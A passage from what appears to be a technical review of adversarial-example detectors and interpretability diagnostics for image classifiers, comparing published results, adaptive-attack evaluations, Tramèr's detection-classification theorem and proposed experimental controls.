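GraphRectify was tested on transferring detectors between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, on three datasets. The attack budget was 8/255, and each test used 1,024 images. The average AUC was 87.7% with GraphRectify and 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. All these attacks were also designed to evade the detector, so the scores aren't comparable with those of NeuroTrace or the functional-attribution method.

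GraphRectify's advantage depended on having enough data for the new classifier. With 1% of the training images, it averaged 76.4%, compared with 78.9% for training from scratch. With 5% or more, GraphRectify was better on average, but it did worse on STL-10, the smallest dataset, until it had 25% of the images. The average AUC rose most in the move to MobileNetV2, from 78.1% to 85.0%.

Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave an average AUC of 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the idea that a detector learns what is normal for one network, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. In the move to MobileNetV2, at least some of the conversion layers had random, untrained values because the two networks' layer sizes didn't match. The attacks also lowered the suspicion scores of adversarial images, so even a detector with no useful information could score below 50%.

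### A detector that uses only the image

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not use the network, so it avoids the problem of moving a detector between networks. It describes each image with 51 numbers. Nine measure the image's fine and coarse detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of its changes in brightness, two measure edges and texture, and the last measures how the image compares with a reference set of normal images. A small standard classifier, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, then uses these numbers to label the image as adversarial or normal.

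They tested three such classifiers on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. The best version used boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules. Yang and colleagues compared it with HSGL, a detector that groups images by which of the network's units are active:

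| Detector | Accuracy on the attack used in training | Average accuracy on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, boosted trees | 99.5–99.85% | 92.4–98.1% |
| HSGL, active units | 98.1–98.9% | 84.4–85.7% |

The ranges cover the four choices of training attack, and the averages in the last column include a test on all four attacks mixed together. The two detectors were almost equal on familiar attacks, but the image-based detector was clearly better on unfamiliar ones. But HSGL is only one activation-based method, and researchers may not tune an older method used for comparison as carefully as their own. FeatureLens could also have picked up accidental differences in how the clean and adversarial images were resized or saved.

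Yang and colleagues also found that the detector's accuracy rose with the perturbation budget. They trained and tested it on images altered to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.8% at a budget of 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. The 64/255 budget is close to NeuroTrace's maximum of 0.3, so at least part of NeuroTrace's success could come from traces that are visible in the pixels.

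The network computes its activations from an image's pixels, so they can't contain information about the image that the pixels lack. They can make that information easier to use, but on these standard attacks 51 simple measurements seem to be enough. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that an attack disturbs the network's internal structure in a distinctive way. Ben Hmida and Khan compared NeuroTrace only with another graph-based detector. Running an image-based detector on the same images would show how much the graphs add.

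Still, pixels alone can't show whether a particular network has been fooled. The same altered image might fool one classifier and not another, but FeatureLens would give it the same score in both cases. This limits its use for diagnosis, though not for rejecting every manipulated image. Many of the false positives in Katzir and Elovici's experiment were images the network had misclassified, which suggests that activations carry some of the missing information. A more direct test would compare successful attacks with failed attacks of the same size. The pixel changes would be similar in both groups, so a detector that could tell them apart would have to be using something about the network's response.

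## Does detection hold when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the attacks in these tests tried only to change the network's label within the perturbation budget, and did not try to keep the network's activations normal. A high detection score therefore shows only that the detector catches the kind of adversarial images these attacks produce. Other images that fool the network may produce quite different activations.

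Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a dog photograph all get the label "horse", and 990 of them have unusual activations. An attacker who ignores the detector will produce one of those 990 about 99% of the time, so the detector looks excellent. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the detector and searches for one of the other ten. If these searches succeed, the detection rate falls to zero, although neither the network nor the detector has changed.

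In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they reviewed, using attacks tailored to each one. They concluded that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs are not. A tailored attack later defeated Roth and colleagues' log-odds test as well.

Knowing how a detector is used can also help an attacker. The batch test in *USAD* checks whether a batch of inputs differs from clean images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs larger batches as the share of adversarial inputs shrinks, and that it can't distinguish a batch from clean data as that share approaches zero. The test therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs to fool the network only once.

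### Training a verifier against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tried to build a detector that withstands adaptive attacks. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The training uses *activation signatures*, which record what a few activations normally look like for each class:

1. For a class such as "horse", they collect activations from late layers of the classifier. They do this for real horses and for adversarial images that the classifier mislabels "horse".
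2. They select up to 256 activations that best separate the two groups. The signature stores each one's median over the real horses and a measure of its spread.
3. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. Throughout its training, they generate new adversarial images that fool the classifier, make the verifier doubt the true label, and have activations close to the signature of the false class.
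4. They train the verifier to give these images their original labels. On clean images, it also learns to match the classifier's probabilities.

The distance between an image and a signature is:

distance = average over the selected activations of h((activation − median) / spread)

Here h(q) is q²/2 if q is between −1 and 1, and |q| − 1/2 otherwise. An activation three spreads from its median therefore adds 2.5 to the sum instead of the 4.5 that q²/2 would give, so a few extreme values don't dominate. The generated images must also be closer to the signature of the false class than to those of other classes.

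Like Feng and colleagues' class profiles, signatures are based on the assumption that a small set of units characterises a class. But signatures use activations instead of gradients, and the activations are chosen for how well they separate real members of the class from inputs misclassified as belonging to it.

After training, the system no longer needs the signatures. The classifier labels the image, and the verifier supplies the score:

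suspicion = 1 − the verifier's probability for the classifier's label

If the classifier labels an attacked image of a dog "horse" and the verifier gives "horse" a probability of 20%, the suspicion is 0.8. Each label has its own threshold, and about 95% of clean images with that label fall below it. If the threshold for "horse" is 0.6, the system rejects the image.

### Attacking each detector directly

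Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four other detectors on a ResNet-18, using a budget of 8/255. For each detector, they ran an attack that tried to fool the classifier and lower that detector's own score at the same time. They then kept 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier and counted how many the detector accepted. The results for CIFAR-10 are averages over three training runs:

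| Detector | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.10% | 38.83% | 57.23% |
| Simple classifier trained on activations | 3.03% | 0% | 98.00% |
| Highest class probability | 2.72% | 0.50% | 99.37% |
| Energy (a score based on all the logits) | 1.92% | 0.60% | 99.27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100% because the last one uses thresholds set in advance on other clean images.

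An AUC of 0.55% is much worse than guessing. It means the detector gives the clean image a more suspicious score than the adversarial one in over 99 pairs out of 100. This can happen because ordinary photographs vary. A real horse may be half hidden or seen from an odd angle, which puts its features some way from the class average. The attack, however, can keep adjusting a dog photograph until its features are closer to the "horse" average than those of almost any real horse.

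The score still separates attacked images from clean ones, but in the wrong direction. A defender could flag images that look too normal, which would catch nearly all of these attacks. But this would miss the standard attacks that the detector was originally good at catching, and an adaptive attacker could aim for an average score instead.

An attacker can evade a detector without making every adversarial image look less suspicious than the clean ones, as long as the adversarial images stay below the detection threshold. On STL-10, the detector trained on activations had an AUC of 36.96%, so the adversarial image looked more suspicious in over a third of adversarial-clean pairs, but the detector still accepted every adversarial image.

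The Mahalanobis detector in this test is a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' method. It ignores how the features vary together, so it couldn't distinguish photo A from photo B in the earlier two-feature example. The full method might be harder to evade, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

The verifier is clearly better than the other four, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks. Its acceptance rates on SVHN and STL-10 are similar, at 56.90% and 51.30%. Two attacks it hadn't trained on gave almost the same results as the one it had. This is only modest evidence that the verifier generalizes, because both attacks had the same budget as the training attack and also targeted the verifier's score, and one of them finished with the same procedure the verifier had trained on.

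### Which part of the verifier works?

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the method with parts removed. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the full verifier had an AUC of 81.66%. When the verifier was not trained on the generated adversarial images, its AUC fell to 0.98% and it accepted 99.80% of attacks. A second network therefore doesn't protect the classifier by itself, because an attacker can fool both networks at once.

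Removing the signatures improved detection. Over three training runs, the mean AUC rose from 79.10% to 83.24%, and the share of attacks accepted fell from 57.23% to 51.07%. The AUC also rose on SVHN, from 80.50% to 85.54%. This may be because training images that also have to imitate a signature challenge the verifier less. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far consider the main benefit of using them.

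These experiments count against the idea that a class's characteristic activations can expose an attack. The detector that relied on activations failed almost completely, and the verifier detected attacks better when its training did not use the signatures. The verifier's success comes from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to make classifiers robust.

The verifier's drop in clean accuracy also looks similar to that of adversarial training. On 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier was right 85.70% of the time and the original classifier 93.43%, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 points between robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. With two networks, the original classifier still provides the labels, so its accuracy doesn't fall, but users have to run a second network and 5.55% of clean images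 are rejected.

### A different measure of size

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks that limit the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each colour value. With a limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.63% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

The detector's AUC was still 64.54%, above the 50% expected from guessing. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught only 2.73% of the attacks, fewer than if it had flagged 5% of images at random. The adversarial images scored as more suspicious than a typical clean image, but nearly all of them stayed just below the threshold. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be better than chance even when the detector fails at the threshold the system uses.

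The size of the attack may explain part of this failure. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.74, so the limit of 3.0 allowed changes up to 1.7 times as long as any used to train the verifier. On STL-10, the verifier accepted only 37.60% of these attacks. If the STL-10 images were used at their full width of 96 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value would have a length of 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 would have been comparatively small. Testing several lengths on each dataset would be a fairer way to check whether the protection carries over.

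### Adaptive attacks differ in strength

GraphRectify, the method for moving a detector between networks, was also tested against attacks designed to evade it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an average AUC of 91.5% for it on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.10% for the verifier. But GraphRectify was trained only on attacks against the classifier, and without adaptive training the verifier's AUC fell to 0.98%. Both results could be right, since the detectors differ, but the attacks on GraphRectify may have been weaker.

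The results for individual attacks support this suspicion. Averaged over all three datasets, GraphRectify's AUC was 83.6% against a one-step attack, 87.4% against 20 steps and 91.2% against a different attack with 100 steps. More steps should help an attacker evade the detector, but here the longest attack was the easiest to detect. Perhaps the longer attacks mostly used their extra steps to fool the classifier more thoroughly. The one-step attack may also have left some images almost harmless, which would make them harder to detect. In either case, a high AUC against a weak "adaptive" attack is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

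GraphRectify's detection accuracy is also less impressive than its AUC. With a fixed threshold, it correctly classified 70.8% of inputs as clean or adversarial across the whole experiment.

### What a robust detector would imply

No experiment can try every attack. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which gives another way to judge a detection claim.

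The proof covers systems that either label an image or reject it. Such a system protects an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr's classifier uses this system to label a possibly altered image as follows:

1. If the system accepts the image, the classifier returns its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and returns that label.

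This search always gives the right answer if the attacker changed the original image by at most ε/2 and the system protects that original at ε. It must find something, because the clean original is within range and the system accepts it. Anything else it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the system never accepts a wrong label.

For example, a system might protect a pixel with a brightness of 100 against changes of up to 8 levels. If the attacker changes the pixel to 104, the search covers 100 to 108, which includes the original brightness and stays within 8 levels of it.

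The same principle appears in error-correcting codes. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

The theorem has several conditions:

- **The system must withstand every possible change within ε.** A high detection rate on a few chosen attacks isn't enough.
- **The measure of size must obey the triangle inequality**, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The proof doesn't cover stickers or patches if their size is the number of neighbouring pixels they change, because that isn't a proper distance.
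- **Computing power must be unlimited.** For a CIFAR-10 image and a search range of 4 levels, each of the 3,072 values has nine options, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check.

The resulting classifier is therefore useless in practice. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data limits today's robust classifiers more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and the difficulty is doing as well on new ones. If Tramèr is right, a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier should surprise us even if the classifier is too slow to run. Tramèr doesn't prove this part of the argument and leaves open whether extra computation could produce more robust classifiers.

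### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, Tramèr converts a detector's published error rates into a minimum share of protected images:

share protected ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − missed attacks − ordinary classification errors

One detector in the study had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Together, the detector and classifier therefore handle at least 56% of images correctly (100% minus the three error rates) when the changes have a total length of up to 4.0. By the theorem, a classifier alone could then be right on 56% of images for changes of up to 2.0, but the best one Tramèr knew of was right on 10%.

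Tramèr checked 14 detectors in this way, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any in existence. Three of the 14 appeared earlier:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Share protected, if the claim holds | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
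| Roth and colleagues (log-odds) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The figures are implausible mainly because most of these papers tested only fixed attacks. The log-odds test was one of the two whose figures did not exceed those of the best classifiers, but adaptive attacks still defeated it. The check can therefore raise doubts about a claim, but passing it does not show that the claim is true.

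The same calculation applies to NeuroTrace. Against its hardest attack, it caught 89% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its classifier was wrong about 5% of the time. If it did as well against every attack at the tested budget of 0.3, it would protect at least 83% of images. That would imply a classifier with 83% accuracy at a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% at 8/255. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues don't claim such robustness and call adaptive attacks a crucial next step, but readers could easily mistake their near-perfect scores for evidence of it.

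*Learning to Verify* makes a much more believable claim for its verifier. The classifier was right on about 93% of clean images, and the verifier caught about 43% of successful attacks, so together they protect roughly 40% of images at 8/255. Tramèr's table lists 79% for the best classifier at half that budget, so the verifier's result doesn't imply a breakthrough. The best robust classifiers also protect far more images at the full 8/255 without rejecting any, although they are much larger networks.

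The theorem also works in the other direction. A classifier robust at ε/2 can become a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. However, the detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship well. Tramèr cites a classifier that provably withstands all changes up to 4/255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a separately developed detector that provably protects 37% at 8/255.

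Rejecting inputs can therefore roughly double the attack budget a system withstands, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites this work in its guide to attacks on machine learning and concludes that detection is about as hard as designing other defences. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification as the three main approaches that have proved resilient.

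### When a non-adaptive detector is still useful

Not every attacker can study the detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) surveyed published cases of "real-world" attacks and found that robust methods help most when attackers can get the model, either by stealing it or because the company ships it to users. If the model and detector stay on a company's own servers, a detector that would fail against a fully informed attacker may still stop many attackers who know less.

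Keeping the detector secret offers only limited protection. According to NIST, attackers can fool a classifier even when they can only query it, and they typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A detector that tells users whether it has rejected an image gives attackers similar feedback, so limiting repeated attempts would also matter.

Real attackers may also use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages from their appearance. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing small perturbations. A detector could be useful here even if it could not withstand adaptive attacks, but it would need testing on images like these, because a high score on PGD is little evidence that it would catch them.

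Investigators could also run a new detector, even a slow one such as NeuroTrace, on stored images after an incident. Attackers could not have tuned an image to evade a detector that didn't exist yet. The results would be less reliable for images submitted after the method became public, because attackers could have adapted to it.

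## Which tests must a diagnosis pass before it is believed?

A diagnosis can pass several of the usual tests and still be wrong, because each test rules out only one particular mistake. Several results in this field looked convincing until someone added the right comparison. Pasichnyk's repair worked, but ten other choices of layers worked better. Detectors with near-perfect scores failed once an attacker targeted them.

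### Stating a claim that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They take one hypothesis and strengthen it in steps. The weakest version is that neurons selective for some feature are the "foundation" of a network, which is untestable because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The next version is that such neurons exist. An experiment could refute this, but finding a few means little unless we know how many to expect by chance.

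The third version predicts that removing the neurons lowers test accuracy. The strongest version predicts which images the network will classify less accurately. For example, removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a mixture of many neurons lowers accuracy more than removing single ones.

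By this standard, Feng and colleagues' sparsity claim is a weak hypothesis. Their diagrams show that each class has some bright kernels, but not how many would be bright by chance. A stronger claim would be that switching off the ten kernels with the highest index for "dog" lowers accuracy on dogs, relative to other classes, more than switching off ten comparable kernels does.

### Comparable random kernels

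Switching off any ten kernels may do some damage, so the kernels a diagnosis picks out should be compared with random kernels from the same layer that have activations of similar size. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that the summed size of a kernel's weights is one of the best known signs of its importance. A method that picked kernels with large weights could therefore beat unmatched random ones without finding anything specific to the class.

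In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used random neurons to check other researchers' claim that a small set of neurons in language models is linked to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered 49.6% of trivia questions correctly. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered its accuracy to 47.2%, and switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

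Switching off random neurons also produced more than half of the accuracy drop seen with the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues report a highly significant effect, but their test compares the model with the selected neurons switched off to the intact model, so it doesn't show that the remaining 1-point difference between selected and random neurons is real. In a second model, switching off random neurons raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.4%, which suggests that differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Repeating the test with many random sets of neurons would show how much the results normally vary.

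### Necessary and sufficient kernels

A unit can track a class closely and still have little effect on the network's output. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but removing it hardly affected the network's ability to tell the two apart. In image classifiers, Barrett and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's class selectivity and the largest drop in any class's accuracy when the unit is removed, so selectivity would account for about 5% of the variation in that drop.

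Kernels are *necessary* for a class if the network can't recognise it without them, and *sufficient* if the network can recognise it with only them. The ski resort experiment tested both. We can test the explanation of a single error in a similar way. Suppose the network labels a horse "dog", and someone attributes the error to five kernels:

1. Setting those five kernels to their average activations over all classes should change the answer to "horse".
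2. Copying their activations from the misclassified horse into a correctly classified one should change that answer to "dog".
3. Neither change should work as well with five comparable kernels.

The first step uses averages over all classes because typical horse activations would supply the right answer, as in the *Transformer Doctor* experiment.

A common objection to switching off kernels is that it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If a kernel is always active on photographs, setting its map to zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the kernel's usual role. Replacing the map with its average activation, or with its activation on another photograph, is a less extreme change. Switching off matched random kernels is also a useful control because it creates a similarly unusual state. If switching off the selected kernels does far more damage, the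 unusual state alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Leavitt and Morcos raise the deeper objection that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn such a kernel at all, which led them to penalise selectivity during training. But an engineer usually wants to know why one particular network fails, and ablation can help with that.

### Would the method select the same kernels again?

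A ranking may depend on which images were in the sample. To check this, researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, and rank the kernels again. They repeat this several times, then compare the kernels selected from each pair of rankings by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of kernels in both selections divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share eight kernels have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. Two random sets of ten from a layer of 512 would share 0.2 kernels on average.

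A ranking can be stable across image samples for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. With a pooled linear head and logits, the correlation index is the size of a stored weight, so every sample of images gives the same ranking. The similarity between rankings would be 1 even in an untrained network.

A harder test is to retrain the network from a different random starting point. Lists of kernels can't be compared directly between the resulting networks, because kernel 17 may have a different role in each. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which the units of networks retrained this way covered overlapping parts of feature space, although individual units differed. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole experiment on each network and check whether the conclusion holds, for example that ten kernels are enough to disable a class.

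### Could other kernels do the same job?

Even a stable selection may be arbitrary if several kernels carry the same information. Suppose two kernels always produce identical maps with an average of a. Together they add (w₁ + w₂)a to a logit, so only the sum of their weights matters:

| Weights | Amount added to the logit | Correlation index | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
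| 2 and 0 | 2a | 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2a | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 2a | 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |

All three networks give the same answers, but the index suggests that the class depends on one kernel in the first network and on both kernels in the other two.

The last two columns suggest a way to find interchangeable kernels. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, is the same for the first two rows, so a classifier trained with it may arbitrarily keep one kernel and drop the other. An L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, favours sharing the weight equally. If classifiers trained with the two penalties rank very different kernels highest, many of the kernels are probably interchangeable.

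Cavus and colleagues include this comparison in a five-step protocol for claims that a few neurons are responsible for some behaviour. The results are for Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions:

| Step | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation with neurons outside the selection | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with one | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
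| 2. Stability over at least five resamples | Average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| 3. Overlap between L1 and L2 selections | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| 4. Comparison with random neurons from the same layers | No clear difference in effect | 47.2% accuracy, against 48.2% for random neurons (trivia only) |
| 5. Overlap between datasets and models | Average Jaccard similarity at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

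The selected neurons were still useful for detecting hallucinations, with an AUC of 97% on biomedical questions and 81% on trivia. A detector trained on trivia reached an AUC of 87% on biomedical questions, although the selections for the two datasets shared only four neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate detection and localisation separately. A few neurons can be enough to detect a behaviour even when many others would have worked as well.

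The protocol was built for language models, and its thresholds are presented as empirical guidelines. The first step also needs a baseline, because each neuron had nearly 350,000 possible partners and even a randomly chosen neuron might often correlate above 0.7 with one of them. A CNN layer with 512 channels offers far fewer partners, so the right threshold could be quite different. Researchers could set it by running the same steps on randomly chosen kernels.

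A repair can still be useful when the diagnosis behind it fails the uniqueness test. If the network gets its evidence for "dog" from kernel 1, changing kernel 1 may fix a problem even though kernel 2 carries the same information. But failing the test does rule out the claim that only kernel 1 carries that information.

### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A method for finding faults in a network's weights should give a different result when those weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to the network. They replaced learned weights with random ones and measured how similar the new map was to the original, mainly by rank correlation.

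The randomisation test has two versions. The cascading version starts with the final layer and randomises one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others intact. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

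For some methods, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the map's values. After several layers had been randomised, the integrated gradients maps still looked like the original bird, so a person could easily have missed that the network had changed. Their absolute values also remained correlated with those of the original map, but when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

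Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so a saliency map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't explain how images relate to those labels. A network trained on shuffled labels could also provide a baseline for *Model Doctor*'s diagrams. If it has just as few bright kernels per class, that sparsity isn't evidence of how a network recognises dogs.

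#### The correlation index under this test

With a pooled linear head and logits, the index of kernel k for class n is |w_nk|, as derived earlier, which includes no convolutional weights. In the four-kernel example, the "dog" indices are 2.0, 0.1, 1.5 and 0. If we replace every convolution kernel with random numbers, the network can no longer distinguish dogs from trucks, but the indices don't change, so their rank correlation with the original profile is exactly 1.

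The cascading test would miss this problem. It randomises the final layer first, so the index changes at the first step and appears to pass. Only the independent version, or a cascade that starts from the first layer, would show that the index does not depend on the rest of the network.

Under these conditions, the last-layer index can't locate damage to any convolution kernel, however severe. For example, planting a fault in kernel 3 would not change that kernel's index.

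#### Can randomisation tests mislead?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn against using randomisation tests to rank methods, because the tests unfairly favour noisy ones. A map of pure noise would get an excellent score, since it changes completely each time. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but much better on a test that blurred parts of the image to see which ones affected the network's answer.

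Randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above can't make that patch affect the output, so a good saliency map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not change completely either.

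These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good method should depend on the weights, and their objections don't justify trusting an index that stays the same when every convolutional layer has random weights.

### A hypothetical study

A hypothetical study could test whether the ten last-layer kernels with the highest index for a class matter more to that class than comparable kernels do. The network would be a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its final feature space has 512 channels, and "kernel" here means one of these channels after the network has added the bypass signal.

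1. Train five networks from different random starting points, each on the same 45,000 of the 50,000 training images. Keep the other 5,000 for ranking and matching, and the 10,000 test images for scoring.
2. For each class, select the ten kernels with the highest index.
3. Draw 1,000 random sets of ten from the other 502 kernels. Match each selected kernel with one whose average activation on the ranking images is similar.
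4. Replace each chosen kernel's activation with its average over the ranking images, and measure accuracy on the test images. The *specific damage* is the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other nine.
5. Count the class as a pass if the selected kernels do at least 5 percentage points more specific damage than the median random set, and if at most four of the 1,000 random sets do as much damage as they do.

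The limit of four keeps the probability of passing by chance at about 0.5% per class, since (4 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.005. For a network with ten classes, the probability of at least one chance pass is at most about 5%.

The researchers would also publish in advance the result that would refute the claim, such as fewer than eight of the ten classes passing in at least three of the five networks.

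Suppose switching off the selected kernels lowers accuracy on dogs from 90% to 60% and on the other classes by an average of 2 points. The specific damage is the difference, 28 points. If random sets of kernels cause a median specific damage of 3 points and a maximum of 11, the dog class passes the test. It fails if 40 random sets cause 28 points or more, even though accuracy on dogs fell by 30 points.

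Using separate images for ranking and scoring avoids the problem with the AlexNet ablations. The last-layer index uses no information from the images, but the matching does, and any better ranking would too. The experiment takes little computation because each network processes every image only once. After that, the experiment changes only the 512 averages that enter the final layer.

Earlier ablations of late layers suggest that removing the selected kernels would probably do more damage than removing the comparison kernels. A tougher comparison would be with the ten kernels that contribute most to the class's logit on the ranking images. If removing those did clearly more damage, there would be little reason to use the index. Even a clear success would show only that large final-layer weights matter to their class, not that the index can find a defective convolution kernel, which the randomisation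 argument already rules out.

### Controls for an attack detector

Claims about attacks need different controls. A test with only clean images and successful attacks can't show what a detector is responding to. Four other groups of images can help:

| Images | What it means if the detector flags many of them |
|---|---|
| Clean images that the network misclassifies | It responds to errors in general |
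| Clean images with random noise of the same size as the attack | It responds to any disturbance |
| Attacked images that the network still classifies correctly | It responds to traces of the attack, whether or not the attack worked |
| Images from an attack not used in training, if it flags few of them | It has learned the marks of particular attacks |

Ma and colleagues used noisy images in testing as well as in training. In their test of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the noisy images had almost the same local intrinsic dimensionality as clean ones. This is good evidence that their detector responds to more than the size of the change to an image.

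The noise should also resemble the attack in form. FGSM shifts nearly every colour value up or down by the same amount, while Gaussian noise changes some values a lot and others hardly at all. Random shifts of the same fixed size would be a fairer control. An even stricter control would be to add the changes computed for one image to a different image, because they keep the pixel statistics of the attack but usually won't fool the network.

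#### Ordinary mistakes

Ma and colleagues discarded every clean image that their classifiers misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 network was 84.56% accurate, so this removed about 15% of the clean images, probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 5% of correctly classified images and 50% of misclassified ones. The false-positive rate over all clean images would be about 12%, but a test that left out the misclassified images would report 5%.

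*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compared a network's class probabilities for an image with those for its mirror image. The probabilities tended to stay the same for correctly classified images and to change for both adversarial images and ordinary mistakes. They changed more for adversarial images. A change in the probabilities can therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't establish that the image is adversarial.

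*AdvCheck* (2023) reports a similar overlap for several detectors of adversarial inputs. When given 500 misclassified training images and 500 images altered to imitate bad weather, existing detectors flagged about 70% on average, and the paper's new method flagged up to 97%. *AdvCheck* presents this as an advantage, but someone investigating an attack would count these detections as false alarms.

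#### New attacks, new networks and simple baselines

A detector may recognise only the patterns that one attack program produces, so at least one kind of attack should be kept out of training and used for testing. Detection can also depend on the attack's settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack can stop just past the decision boundary or continue until the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label. When Bahat and colleagues raised this confidence setting, the changes to the image hardly grew, but two competing detectors became much worse, including one that flagged images whose highest class probability was low. Lu and colleagues likewise found limitations in local intrinsic dimensionality when they tested it at different confidence levels.

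The classifier's own confidence is the simplest baseline, because the network already computes it. If an attack produces a low-confidence prediction, that low confidence may reveal the attack as well as an elaborate analysis of activations does. A new detector should be compared with this baseline, and with a detector that uses only the pixels, on attacks that produce low-confidence predictions and on attacks that produce high-confidence ones.

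Researchers should also test the detector on more than one network and run each test more than once. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved a detector to another network without adapting it, its AUC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points over three random starting points, so a single run could have been misleading about how badly the transfer failed.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far split the training images for their verifier into four parts: 20% to build activation signatures, 50% to train the verifier, 15% to choose the best version and 15% to set the alarm thresholds. They used the official test images only for the final evaluation. Tuning a detector's threshold on the test images may make its false-positive rate look lower than it is.

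### When attacks are rare
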